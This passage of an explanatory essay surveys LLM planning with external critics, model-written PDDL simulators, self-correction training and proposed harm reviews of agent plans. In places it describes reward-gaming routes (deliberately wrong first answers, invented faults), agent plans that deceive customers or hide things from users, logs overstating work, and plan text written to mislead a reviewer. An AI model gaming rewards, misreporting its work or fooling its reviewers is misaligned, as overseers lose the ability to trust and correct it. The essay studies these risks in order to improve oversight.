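The researchers let language models act as soft critics but not as hard ones, because only a sound hard critic can guarantee a correct plan. An expert helps write the rules once for each domain, and the user clarifies the goal once for each problem, but neither takes part in the loop.

*Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) tested the loop on four kinds of scheduling problem. In one of them, Travel Planner, the model has to build an itinerary from lists of flights, restaurants and rooms. For a three-day trip to Myrtle Beach, GPT-4o-mini chose a room that required a longer stay and a breakfast that wasn't in the data. The critics flagged both errors, and the model had to revise the plan.

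The table compares a single attempt with up to ten rounds of the loop.

| Task | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with critics | Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel Planner | 8.3% | 23.9% | 4.4% | 25.0% |
| Trip Planning (ordering cities) | 3.4% | 40.0% | 39.4% | 47.0% |
| Meeting Planning | 49.1% | 59.8% | 57.1% | 69.5% |
| Calendar Scheduling | 56.1% | 83.3% | 72.9% | 88.8% |

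The critics were the benchmarks' own scoring programs, so these figures mainly show how often a model could find an acceptable plan within ten tries. GPT-4o failed to find one for three quarters of the Travel Planner requests. The guarantee also covers only what the critics test. In Meeting Planning, the aim is to see as many friends as possible, but the critic checks only whether each meeting can take place, so it would approve a plan to meet one friend when five were free.

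In Calendar Scheduling, GPT-4o-mini did consistently better when it was told why a time didn't work than when it was told only that it didn't. Naming the first conflict helped about as much as naming all of them. Asking for several solutions in each round helped more, raising the final score from 61.6% to 87.4%.

Newer models often need less help. La Malfa and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Flash, working alone, solved 98% of a sample of the Trip Planning problems and 93% of the Calendar Scheduling ones. Outside critics can add little accuracy to a planner this good, but they can still identify its wrong plans.

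### Running the code and checking the proof

Programmers already use outside checks. A compiler rejects code that breaks the rules of the language, and tests run the program and compare its output with the expected result. In mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and the steps before it. Kambhampati and colleagues cite AlphaGeometry, a 2024 system for olympiad geometry, as an example of a loop in which a language model makes suggestions and a program evaluates them.

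A sound checker of this kind can make up for a planner that is nearly always wrong, so success with one is not evidence that a model can critique its own work. If 1% of a model's proofs are correct, it has a 95% chance of producing at least one correct proof in 300 independent tries, and the checker will accept that proof. If the checker is replaced with a critic that accepts 90% of correct proofs and 10% of wrong ones, only about 8% of the proofs the critic accepts will be correct.

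Outside checks also have limits. Tests cover only some of the inputs a program may receive. A proof checker can't verify that the formal statement means what its author intended. An agent can run a command and observe the result instead of predicting it, but this is safe only if the agent can undo the result or work on a copy.

### Letting the model write the rules

A model can also help build the checker. When Gundawar and colleagues asked GPT-4-Turbo to write the critics' code, the critics it produced matched the benchmarks' own after small repairs, such as correcting a function call. A model can go further and write the rules of a whole environment in PDDL or a programming language, so that another program can simulate what each action does. In their survey of text world models, Li and colleagues distinguish this from asking the model to predict the next state. Once written, the simulator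 applies the same rules at every step.

La Malfa and colleagues built a system of this kind. A language model turns a problem stated in ordinary language into a structured list of objects, goals and constraints, and then into PDDL. A classical planner searches for a plan, and a validator reports errors. The model has a limited number of rounds to repair the PDDL. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

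| Problem | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 writing PDDL | Gemini 3 Flash alone | Gemini 3 Flash writing PDDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depots (moving and stacking crates) | 21.3 | 90.0 | 99.2 | 99.0 |
| Logistics | 49.3 | 100 | 96.8 | 97.5 |
| Blocksworld, misleading names | 33.3 | 100 | 97.0 | 97.3 |
| Logistics, misleading names | 7.3 | 100 | 97.5 | 97.3 |
| Calendar Scheduling | 82.9 | 85.3 | 93.0 | 93.0 |
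| Meeting Planning | 85.3 | 81.3 | 84.4 | 84.0 |
| Trip Planning | 5.3 | 3.3 | 98.4 | 98.0 |

Writing PDDL helped GPT-5.4 greatly on the first four problems but made no difference to Gemini, which could already solve nearly all of them. Neither model gained much on the scheduling problems. La Malfa and colleagues attribute this to scheduling being a task of satisfying constraints rather than finding a long sequence of actions.

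This method can fail if the rules don't match the world. Suppose a model writes the rules of Blocksworld but leaves out the requirement that the hand be empty before it picks up a block. A sound verifier using these rules will approve a plan that unstacks A from B, picks up B and stacks it on C, even though the real hand would still be holding A when the plan calls for picking up B.

The benchmark problems come with written rules, so the model only has to translate them into a simulator. To simulate an unfamiliar database, it also has to know what each command does, and it will write any mistaken belief about a command into the simulator.

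Written rules are at least easier to correct than a critic's verdicts on individual plans, because an expert can read the rules once and fix a mistake for every later plan. Developers can also check the simulator's predictions for past actions against the logs. Another option is for people to write the rules themselves. In *SokoBench* (2026), researchers supplied the rules of Sokoban, and the model described only the particular puzzle. A parser then checked that the description was well formed, but this check can miss a wall in the wrong place.

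### Rewarding a better second answer

Training can instead improve the model's own checking. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, started with Gemini 1.5 Flash, which solved 52.6% of a set of competition maths problems at the first attempt but only 41.4% after a prompt saying that its solution might contain an error.

Fine-tuning on examples of corrections barely helped. The model either learned to fix the mistakes in the examples but not the different ones it made after training, or learned to leave its first answer almost unchanged. Ordinary reinforcement learning also taught the model to make few changes to its first answer, because a model can get full reward by answering well the first time and then repeating itself.

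The researchers' method, SCoRe, trains the model in two stages. The first rewards correct second answers while a penalty keeps the first answers close to the original model's, so that the model can earn more only by revising well. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus to the reward for the second:

bonus = α · (r₂ − r₁),

where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If α is 2, correcting a wrong answer earns two extra points and spoiling a correct one costs two. A wrong answer followed by a correct one then earns three points in total, compared with two points for two correct answers, so a model could in principle profit from getting the first answer wrong on purpose. In practice, first answers improved to 60.0%, and second answers reached 64.4%.

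Most of the change came from leaving correct answers alone. The model changed a correct answer to a wrong one on 1.4% of problems, down from 15.8%, while it corrected a wrong answer on 5.8%, up only slightly from 4.6%. The method led to more correction on a programming test, where a second attempt raised the score from 52.4% to 64.6%. Kumar and colleagues trained the model for only one round of revision and did not test it on plans.

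### Rewarding an honest verdict

A correct final answer can hide faulty reasoning. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, therefore trained a model to judge whole proofs. Mathematicians gave sample proofs a score s of 1 if they were complete and rigorous, 0.5 if they had minor gaps and 0 if they were fundamentally wrong. The model had to list each proof's faults and predict its score, s′. Its reward was

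1 − |s′ − s|.

A critic can earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right score while reporting faults that don't exist. GPT-4 had a similar problem in Blocksworld, where it rejected bad plans for the wrong reasons. The team therefore trained a second critic to check whether the reported faults were real, and multiplied the reward by this critic's rating. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the predicted scores remained just as accurate.

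The model that wrote the proofs also had to learn to judge them. Before this training, it tended to call its own proofs correct even when the separate critic could easily find flaws in them. Shao and colleagues rewarded it for the proof and for an accurate assessment of the proof:

R = 0.76 · s + 0.24 · (1 − |s′ − s|) · m,

where s is now the trained critic's score for the proof, s′ is the writer's own score, and m rates the quality of the writer's assessment. A model that writes a worthless proof and calls it perfect earns nothing. If it admits that the proof is worthless and correctly explains why, it earns 0.24. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment earns 1.

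As the proofs improved, their faults became harder to find, so the critic needed new training examples. The team had the critic analyse each new proof many times and check whether the faults it reported were real. In the last two rounds of training, labels produced this way replaced the mathematicians' scores.

For the hardest competition problems, the final model wrote 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times and revised the best ones. It stopped when a proof passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds. Human experts then graded the final proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition in which the best human score was 90.

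The model received no outside feedback while it worked on these problems, so this was self-critique in the strict sense. The competition results don't show how much the critique added, because the model also made many attempts. In a separate test, proofs improved over up to seven rounds of revision, although the team's own critic scored them. The result is evidence against premise 4, that a critic repeats its own planner's mistakes, at least for a critic trained on accurate judgements. Kambhampati and colleagues had allowed for this in 2024, when they wrote that there was no reason to expect relevant critiques from models that hadn't been trained on corrections.

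*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes a similar critic that accepts a proof only if eight separate checks all approve it. In a test of judging proofs, it scored 82.1 on a version of F1, well above GPT-5.5. If each check accepts 95% of correct proofs and 50% of wrong ones, and the checks make independent errors, then all eight will approve 66% of correct proofs and 0.4% of wrong ones. Eight checks by one model will share many errors, so the real benefit is smaller.

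### From proofs to actions

A proof, like a Blocksworld problem, contains everything a critic needs to judge it, while a plan for action often depends on outside facts. Training data for plans are also harder to get. A mathematician can mark a proof by reading it, but labeling a plan requires knowing what would happen if an agent carried it out. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, concludes that the difficulty of checking what agents did often limits their training more than their ability does. Even a log can be misleading, because a summary may include work the agent never did.

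Learning to solve problems doesn't necessarily teach a model to check each step. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) reports that during training on tasks with checkable answers, models became better at judging whether a whole solution was right, but could become worse at checking the reasoning behind it. Among the specialised models, the one trained on tasks with many tool calls was the best at checking steps. Such a model constantly has to interpret the results of its actions, so its training may carry over to checking plans better than training on mathematics does.

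*VeriCUA* (2026) comes closer to everyday action by training a critic to judge whether an agent has completed a task on a computer. Training raised the critic's agreement with the reference verdicts from 73.7% to 82.0%, and the critic also did well in two environments absent from its training. When it could not gather fresh evidence from the computer, the trained critic agreed only 74.1% of the time. It also judged work that the agent had already done, which would be too late to prevent the deletion of a file.

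Developers can also use an outside checker to train the planner. In *Governance Records as Supervision*, Salas (2026) had Qwen3-14B reason out new plans for 32 Blocksworld problems that had changed partway through. The plan validator VAL accepted plans for 24 of them. Salas then trained the same model on the accepted plans to answer without reasoning first. On 80 new problems, the trained model produced 57 valid plans, up from one before training. The original model produced 30 when allowed to reason. Eight repeats of the training gave between 45 and 70 valid plans.

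In a further test, the model chose its own training examples from the same pool, without VAL. Across eight repeats, training on examples selected using VAL had no reliable advantage. This is weak evidence that the model judged plans well, because 13 of the 24 problems had only one candidate. Salas also points out that a verifier checks plans only against its declared rules, so training on approved plans can't teach a model about anything those rules leave out.

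### Plans that no program can check

No program can determine whether a company should enter a new market or how a customer will take an apology. A trial run may also be impossible, because a customer who gets a second apology will remember the first. Kambhampati and colleagues compare such cases to NASA mission planning, where several human and automated critics examine a plan. Each critic can report only that it found no problem from its own perspective.

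In *Internal independent review for language model agent alignment*, Seth Herd proposes that agents review their plans for harm. A copy of the language model that isn't given the discussion that produced the plan answers questions such as how the plan could fail and what its worst side effect could be. Other copies estimate how likely each problem is, and a program averages their estimates. If a possible harm is too serious and too likely, the agent revises the plan or asks a person. Herd expects developers to adopt such reviews because they already want to know whether a plan will work, and checking for harm too takes little extra work.

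Herd's later post *System 2 Alignment* describes reviews before an agent uses a tool or changes its goals or memory, with more effort spent on more important decisions. The reviewer could check each step against a written set of principles, and check whether the step would waste the user's money or change how the agent interprets its goals.

Some harms are visible in the plan itself, just as a missing backup step is. For example, a plan might say to tell customers falsely that their accounts close tomorrow, include a payment above the agent's spending limit, or state an intention to hide something from the user.

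Catching other harms requires a prediction. Suppose an agent plans to email 40,000 customers at once, and the email provider may respond to the sudden burst by blocking the sender, which would also stop the company's invoices from arriving. A reviewer model asked for the worst side effect may mention the block, but only if it knows how providers behave. If the true chance of a block is 5% but every copy of the model estimates 0.5%, averaging their estimates still gives 0.5%. An agent that asks a person only when the estimate exceeds 1% would then send the emails without asking.

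Herd acknowledges that language models have serious blind spots. He warns that a plan could contain text that misleads the reviewer, such as a claim that the plan is very safe, and that an agent might pursue its goals faithfully but interpret them in a way nobody intended. He doesn't consider the review reliable enough for an agent to run without supervision. One commenter on the post argued that short prompts would be inadequate for complicated plans, and that a reviewer of a social reform, for instance, should first load whole textbooks on psychology and sociology. The commenter also worried about the cost of such reviews and about competition from agents that skip them.

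### What an imperfect review is worth

Herd replies that developers will build agents anyway, and that several imperfect safeguards are better than none. For a plan to cause deliberate harm, the copy of the model that wrote it would have to fool every copy that reviews it. *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (2025) offers some support. It reports that, on household tasks, a separate model can find a large share of the faults in a plan by critiquing it in ordinary language, without a formal checker.

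An imperfect review can still prevent much of the harm. Suppose an agent writes 10,000 plans, of which 100 would do serious harm. A review that stops 60 of the harmful plans would leave 40, and a second safeguard that stops half of those would leave 20. The second safeguard would probably stop fewer if it used a model similar to the reviewer's, because it would tend to miss the same plans.

False alarms limit how strict a review can be. If this one also stops 10% of the harmless plans, it raises 990 false alarms along with its 60 correct ones, so about one alarm in 18 is correct. People who have to read every alarm may start approving plans without reading them. Herd expects developers to press for reviews that use fewer resources and veto fewer plans, which he calls a substantial caveat.

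The reply also assumes that people give the agent the same work as before. If they trust the review and let the agent carry out three times as many plans of the same kind, 120 harmful plans will get through instead of the original 100. For the few steps that nobody can undo, such as deleting the only copy of a database, an agent can always ask a person first instead of relying on the review's estimate.
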